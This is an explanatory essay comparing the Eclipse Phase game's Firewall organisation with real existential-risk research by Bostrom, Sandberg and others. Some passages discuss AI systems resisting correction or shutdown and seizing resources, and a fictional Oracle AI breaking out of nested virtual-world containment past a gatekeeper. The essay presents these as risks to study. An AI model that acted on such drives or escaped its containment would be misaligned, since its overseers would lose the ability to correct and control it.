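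According to the core rulebook, Firewall must sometimes go to extremes to stay intact and secret because transhumanity's survival depends on it. Firewall rejects unquestioning loyalty, partly on principle and partly because agents who can't think for themselves are no use in the field. The survival argument is strongest for the bombing, since destroying the small habitat may save lives overall if a swarm really is about to reach a larger one. Killing failed recruits and framing innocent people mainly protect Firewall, so justifying them also requires accepting that nobody else could do its job.

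Some of Firewall's own members object to its methods. Anarchist proxies worry that secret operations will become permanent and authoritarian. Sentinels resent colleagues who manipulate them or keep them ignorant. Proxies sometimes respond by telling an angry sentinel more, and often then make that sentinel a proxy. This may well satisfy the sentinel, but it also means that a critic of the secrecy now helps maintain it.

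The second edition's advice tells gamemasters that Firewall "is not always your characters' friend". It may send new recruits on a morally dubious mission with little information and a high chance of failure, just to test their loyalty, and may later order them to test somebody else. A server may exploit its sentinels or sacrifice them to protect the network.

Under the same advice, gamemasters should not make the organisation a constant enemy of the players, and Firewall should treat most members with respect and care. This is partly practical, since a group that hates its employer has little reason to accept the next mission. Players can still learn to expect a very hard mission when Firewall suddenly provides plenty of money, a large stock of weapons and the best bodies available.

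## How does Firewall compare with real thinking about existential risk?

Eclipse Phase borrowed its central term from philosophy. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) keeps extinction and rewords the second outcome as the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development.

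The second half of the definition covers disasters that people survive. Even the Fall counts as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if the survivors can never recover. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed no one. Firewall's stated aim is narrower. In the second edition's *FireWall* chapter, the proxy Cacophonous gives the organisation one goal, "the continued existence of our species", which Firewall could achieve even if humanity lived under a permanent dictatorship.

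### Researchers and the game

The strongest link between the game and academic research is Anders Sandberg, who wrote "Think Before Asking". Sandberg worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005 and that closed in 2024. Posthuman Studios asked him to review the game, describing him as a neuroscientist and "prominent transhumanist". He also wrote a second adventure, *The Black Spot*, a treasure hunt that may uncover secrets from before the Fall. The players must decide how far to trust El Capitan, a powerful contact whose loyalty to its corporation may be admirable or pathological.

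In *Extinction scenarios*, posted on the game's official forum, Arenamontanus listed the dangers that Firewall's members should worry about. Arenamontanus is a name Sandberg uses online, and the posts refer to "our existential risk research". The list starts with hostile superintelligence and war, but some later entries are less obvious. People who enjoy copying themselves could gradually outnumber everyone else, until evolution had removed consciousness, joy and whatever else makes life worth living. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have become local problems, because transhumanity no longer lives on one planet.

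Another user asked whether everyone retreating into an addictive virtual world would really count as extinction. Arenamontanus, who studied extinction, replied that researchers were discussing the same question, and that Bostrom considered humanity surviving without fulfilling its potential almost as bad as extinction. Jack Graham, who co-wrote both the core rulebook and *Firewall*, joined the discussion and added another danger. If copies of a few people made up most of the population, they would share the same mental weaknesses, and one basilisk hack might work on nearly all of them.

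The publisher, Posthuman Studios, also directs readers to the research. The core rulebook's credits page lists one outside resource, Humanity Plus, a transhumanist association that Bostrom co-founded in 1998 under another name. The rulebook's reading list includes Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, but nothing by Bostrom. However, the publisher's website has a links page that names both Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute.

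JASON, one of Firewall's three parent organisations in the first edition, is a real group of independent scientists who have advised the United States government since 1960, often on secret defence work. The core rulebook correctly connects it with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and credits it with an early warning about climate change. JASON did report on carbon dioxide and the climate in 1979. The reading list includes Ann Finkbeiner's history, *The Jasons*, so the writers evidently knew about the real group. They invented the later split in which many of its members became argonauts.

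The other two organisations only resemble real ones. The game's Lifeboat Institute and Singularity Foundation seem to take their names from the real Lifeboat Foundation and Singularity Institute, with the last words swapped. The Lifeboat Foundation (2010) posted a notice about the game's two groups and reminded readers that there was a real Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It described the fictional groups as player factions, although in the rulebook they are Firewall's predecessors.

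The real Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, resembled the fictional foundation in more than name, since it also wanted to make AI "friendly" by designing its goals carefully. The writers don't seem to have explained their choice of names, so the connection is a likely guess. The fictional foundation secretly builds the Prometheans, whereas the real institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, never built a superintelligence and campaigns for an international halt to attempts to build one.

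There is much less evidence that the game influenced researchers. Two years after Sandberg's adventure about an Oracle, he, Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), an academic paper on the same kind of AI. The dates alone don't show that the game inspired the paper, because Sandberg was already working on these risks and could have drawn on the same ideas for both.

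The creators were writing for a different audience. In *Talking Transhumanism at the Table*, Cross calls Eclipse Phase "a game with an agenda" and says he and his colleagues wanted complete newcomers to understand its transhumanist and political themes. Some researchers wrote adventures or posted about the game, and some of them enjoyed it, but that doesn't mean it changed their work.

### Where the danger in an AI comes from

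In the core rulebook's main account, the TITANs turn on humanity because an alien virus rewrites their goals. The usual real-world argument is that an AI could turn on humanity without anything tampering with its goals. Steve Omohundro set out part of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The argument begins with the claim that intelligence and goals are separate, so a system could be extremely good at achieving a goal that is worthless to us. The second claim is that many different goals call for the same means. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better with more money, computers and energy, and will usually fail if somebody switches it off or changes the goal. A powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reasons to take resources we need and to resist correction, even without any hostility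 toward people.

The TITANs' behaviour before the infection fits this argument quite well, because they were already secretly diverting resources. In the game, though, an alien is responsible for the killing. The two explanations call for different precautions, although neither Bostrom nor the game's writers seem to have compared them. If infection is the danger, people should keep powerful AIs away from alien devices and isolate any that catch the virus. Good goals offer little protection, because the virus corrupted some of the Prometheans too. If the AIs' own goals are the danger, isolation only delays the harm, and designers have to get the goals right before the AIs become too powerful to correct.

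Critics of the real argument reply that it assumes an AI will pursue a fixed goal single-mindedly. A system that learns from human writing and feedback might instead pick up a mixture of habits, including a willingness to stop. That is a good reason to test how actual systems behave, but it doesn't show that they are safe, since habits can fail in situations the training didn't cover.

The Oracle illustrates the real argument better than the TITANs do, because it causes harm while doing what its designers asked. Sandberg also gives its keepers a much more serious containment plan than science fiction villains usually get. Their leader compares the problem to studying a gorgon in a box without seeing her face, because the researchers need information from inside but the wrong information could destroy them.

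The team runs the Oracle in a virtual world inside another virtual world. If it escapes the inner one, it should reach only the outer one, which then freezes. A newly generated gatekeeper AI checks and rewords each answer. The Oracle should find it hard to prepare an attack on the gatekeeper's software because it has never encountered that gatekeeper before. An answer's meaning could still be dangerous, for example if it makes a convincing argument for letting the Oracle out, so the team members expose edited copies of themselves to the answers and watch for strange behaviour.

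The plan fails because the Oracle is clever enough to get through the layers and has a reason to try, since it can answer better from outside. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom are more moderate in their paper. They think an AI that only answers questions might be safer than an unrestricted one, but could still be dangerous.

### What happens when any server can act

A different problem arises when the people fighting a risk can each act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently, and sometimes wrongly, whether the step is a good idea. If the step is harmful, one mistaken member is enough to cause the harm. The group therefore acts too often, even though nobody in it is selfish or unusually careless.

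Firewall's servers are in this position, because they can run most operations without asking the rest of the organisation. Suppose that 20 servers learn of a strange but harmless alien device, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to destroy it. Each has a 95% chance of leaving it alone. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one server destroys the device is:

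1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

With five servers, the chance of destroying the device would be 23%. Better procedures within each server help, but the risk still grows with the number of servers. If an internal vote cut each server's error rate to 1%, the 20 servers together would still have about an 18% chance of destroying the device.

A majority vote of all 20 would almost never make this mistake, since 11 servers would have to be wrong at once. But voting takes time, and a swarm of nanobots may not leave enough of it. Majorities also do badly when few people can recognise a danger. Suppose the device is deadly, but the signs are so obscure that each server has only a 30% chance of spotting them. If servers can act alone, at least one almost certainly will, but in a majority vote those who spot the danger will almost certainly lose.

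A rule that any three servers must agree does fairly well in both cases:

| Rule for destroying the device | Chance of destroying a harmless device | Chance of destroying a deadly one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one server may act | 64% | 99.9% |
| Three servers must agree | 7.5% | 96% |
| A majority must agree | About 1 in 2 billion | 2% |

These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the servers judging independently. Firewall's servers share information through the Eye, so one misleading report could fool many of them. In the extreme case where they all make the same mistakes, the chance of wrongly destroying the device is 5% under every rule, and consulting more servers doesn't help.

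Still, the comparison suggests that Firewall has more options than acting alone or calling a general vote. In many emergencies, a router could ask two other servers for a second opinion. Secrecy makes this harder, because the router may not know which servers understand the problem or may not have permission to tell them about it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in such situations should lean towards doing what the group would do. They can share and discuss their evidence. If they can't talk, each can demand stronger evidence before acting, because the person most eager to act is likely to be the one who has made a mistake. They can also defer to the group, for example by following a majority. Firewall's practice of reviewing proxies afterwards may discourage carelessness, but a conscientious proxy who has misread the evidence will expect the review to go well.

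### Maturity or policing

The creators of Eclipse Phase write in *Quick-Start Rules*, an introduction to the second edition (Boyle, Huete and Cooper, 2023), that attempts to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands are bound to fail and that "only our own maturity as a species can save us".

Rob Boyle gave a fuller version in an interview with Motherboard. He imagines a time when almost anyone can make a plague at home. A government could try to restrict the technology, but he thinks this never works and leads to a security state that is certain to fail. His alternative is to give everybody the technology and make sure people are educated and in touch with each other, so that when one person attacks, the rest can quickly cooperate against the threat. Boyle, an anarchist, cites Rojava, the autonomous region in northern Syria, as evidence that societies can work without hierarchy.

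Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one partly through luck. Nuclear weapons, for example, require materials that are very hard to produce. If people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery, somebody would probably have destroyed city after city, and no government could have erased the knowledge.

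The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and the world can't reliably stop states from harming each other. People's motives also vary so much that a few will want to cause destruction. Bostrom therefore considers two remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group before they act, which might require constant surveillance of everyone. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that such powers could serve a tyrant.

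The best reply to Boyle is that almost everyone would have to be mature. If one person in a million wanted to kill everyone, a population of a billion would contain a thousand such people, however sensible the rest were. His plan could work against a slow plague if people everywhere could make vaccines, but it would do little against a weapon that destroys a habitat in a second. Its success therefore depends heavily on whether defence is faster than attack, which varies by technology.

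Boyle also has a good reply to Bostrom, which is that a system able to watch and stop everyone is itself extremely dangerous, because whoever controls it may be impossible to remove. In the forum thread, Arenamontanus describes this outcome as a surveillance state that uses psychosurgery and violence to suppress dissent forever. Such a state might protect transhumanity from itself while taking away freedom and much happiness. In the second edition, the TITANs began as a system for watching and controlling citizens, so the game's fictional history is also a warning against Bostrom's first remedy.

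Firewall doesn't quite fit either man's view. Its members watch private communications, confiscate or destroy dangerous technology, and kill people to stop outbreaks. That is preventive policing, even though many of them are anarchists and the game's creators expect restriction to fail. Firewall also lacks the public institutions Bostrom would want alongside the policing. One could defend it as a temporary measure that keeps people alive while they mature, but it would then need a way to tell when its work was done.

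A third approach is to make sure that no single disaster can reach everyone. Arenamontanus thinks the people of Eclipse Phase are safer than we are in this respect and calls it "frightening" that all of humanity lives on one planet. Firewall's backups would agree, and so would some real planners. An essay on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, describes a project called Vessel, which aims to create a legacy for humanity, back up Earth's biosphere and help people survive a catastrophe. Distance protects less well against an infection that travels by radio or a superintelligence that follows the survivors.

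### Secrecy and disclosure

Some of Firewall's reasons for secrecy are sound. Publishing the design of a plague helps anyone who wants to make one. A public warning can cause panic when people have no way to protect themselves, and it can reveal to an enemy what Firewall knows. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm, and Sandberg's fictional researchers use it when they discuss the Oracle's answers. These arguments justify withholding dangerous details. They do much less to justify Firewall's habit of blaming innocent people, since an organisation can often admit what it did without explaining how to repeat it.

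Computer security has a partial answer to the problem. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly tells its maker in private, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. Attackers get little help before the flaw is fixed, and other people can later learn from it and check whether the maker acted responsibly. Firewall could sometimes publish details once an outbreak is over, perhaps in an anonymous report. It would have to leave out anything still dangerous, such as a basilisk hack, which no software update can fix if the flaw is in the brain.

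Firewall's false cover stories also hinder Boyle's alternative to policing, in which educated people in touch with each other respond together to an attack. A habitat's residents can't prepare for the next nanoswarm if they believe the last one was an industrial accident, and their neighbours won't know what to look for.
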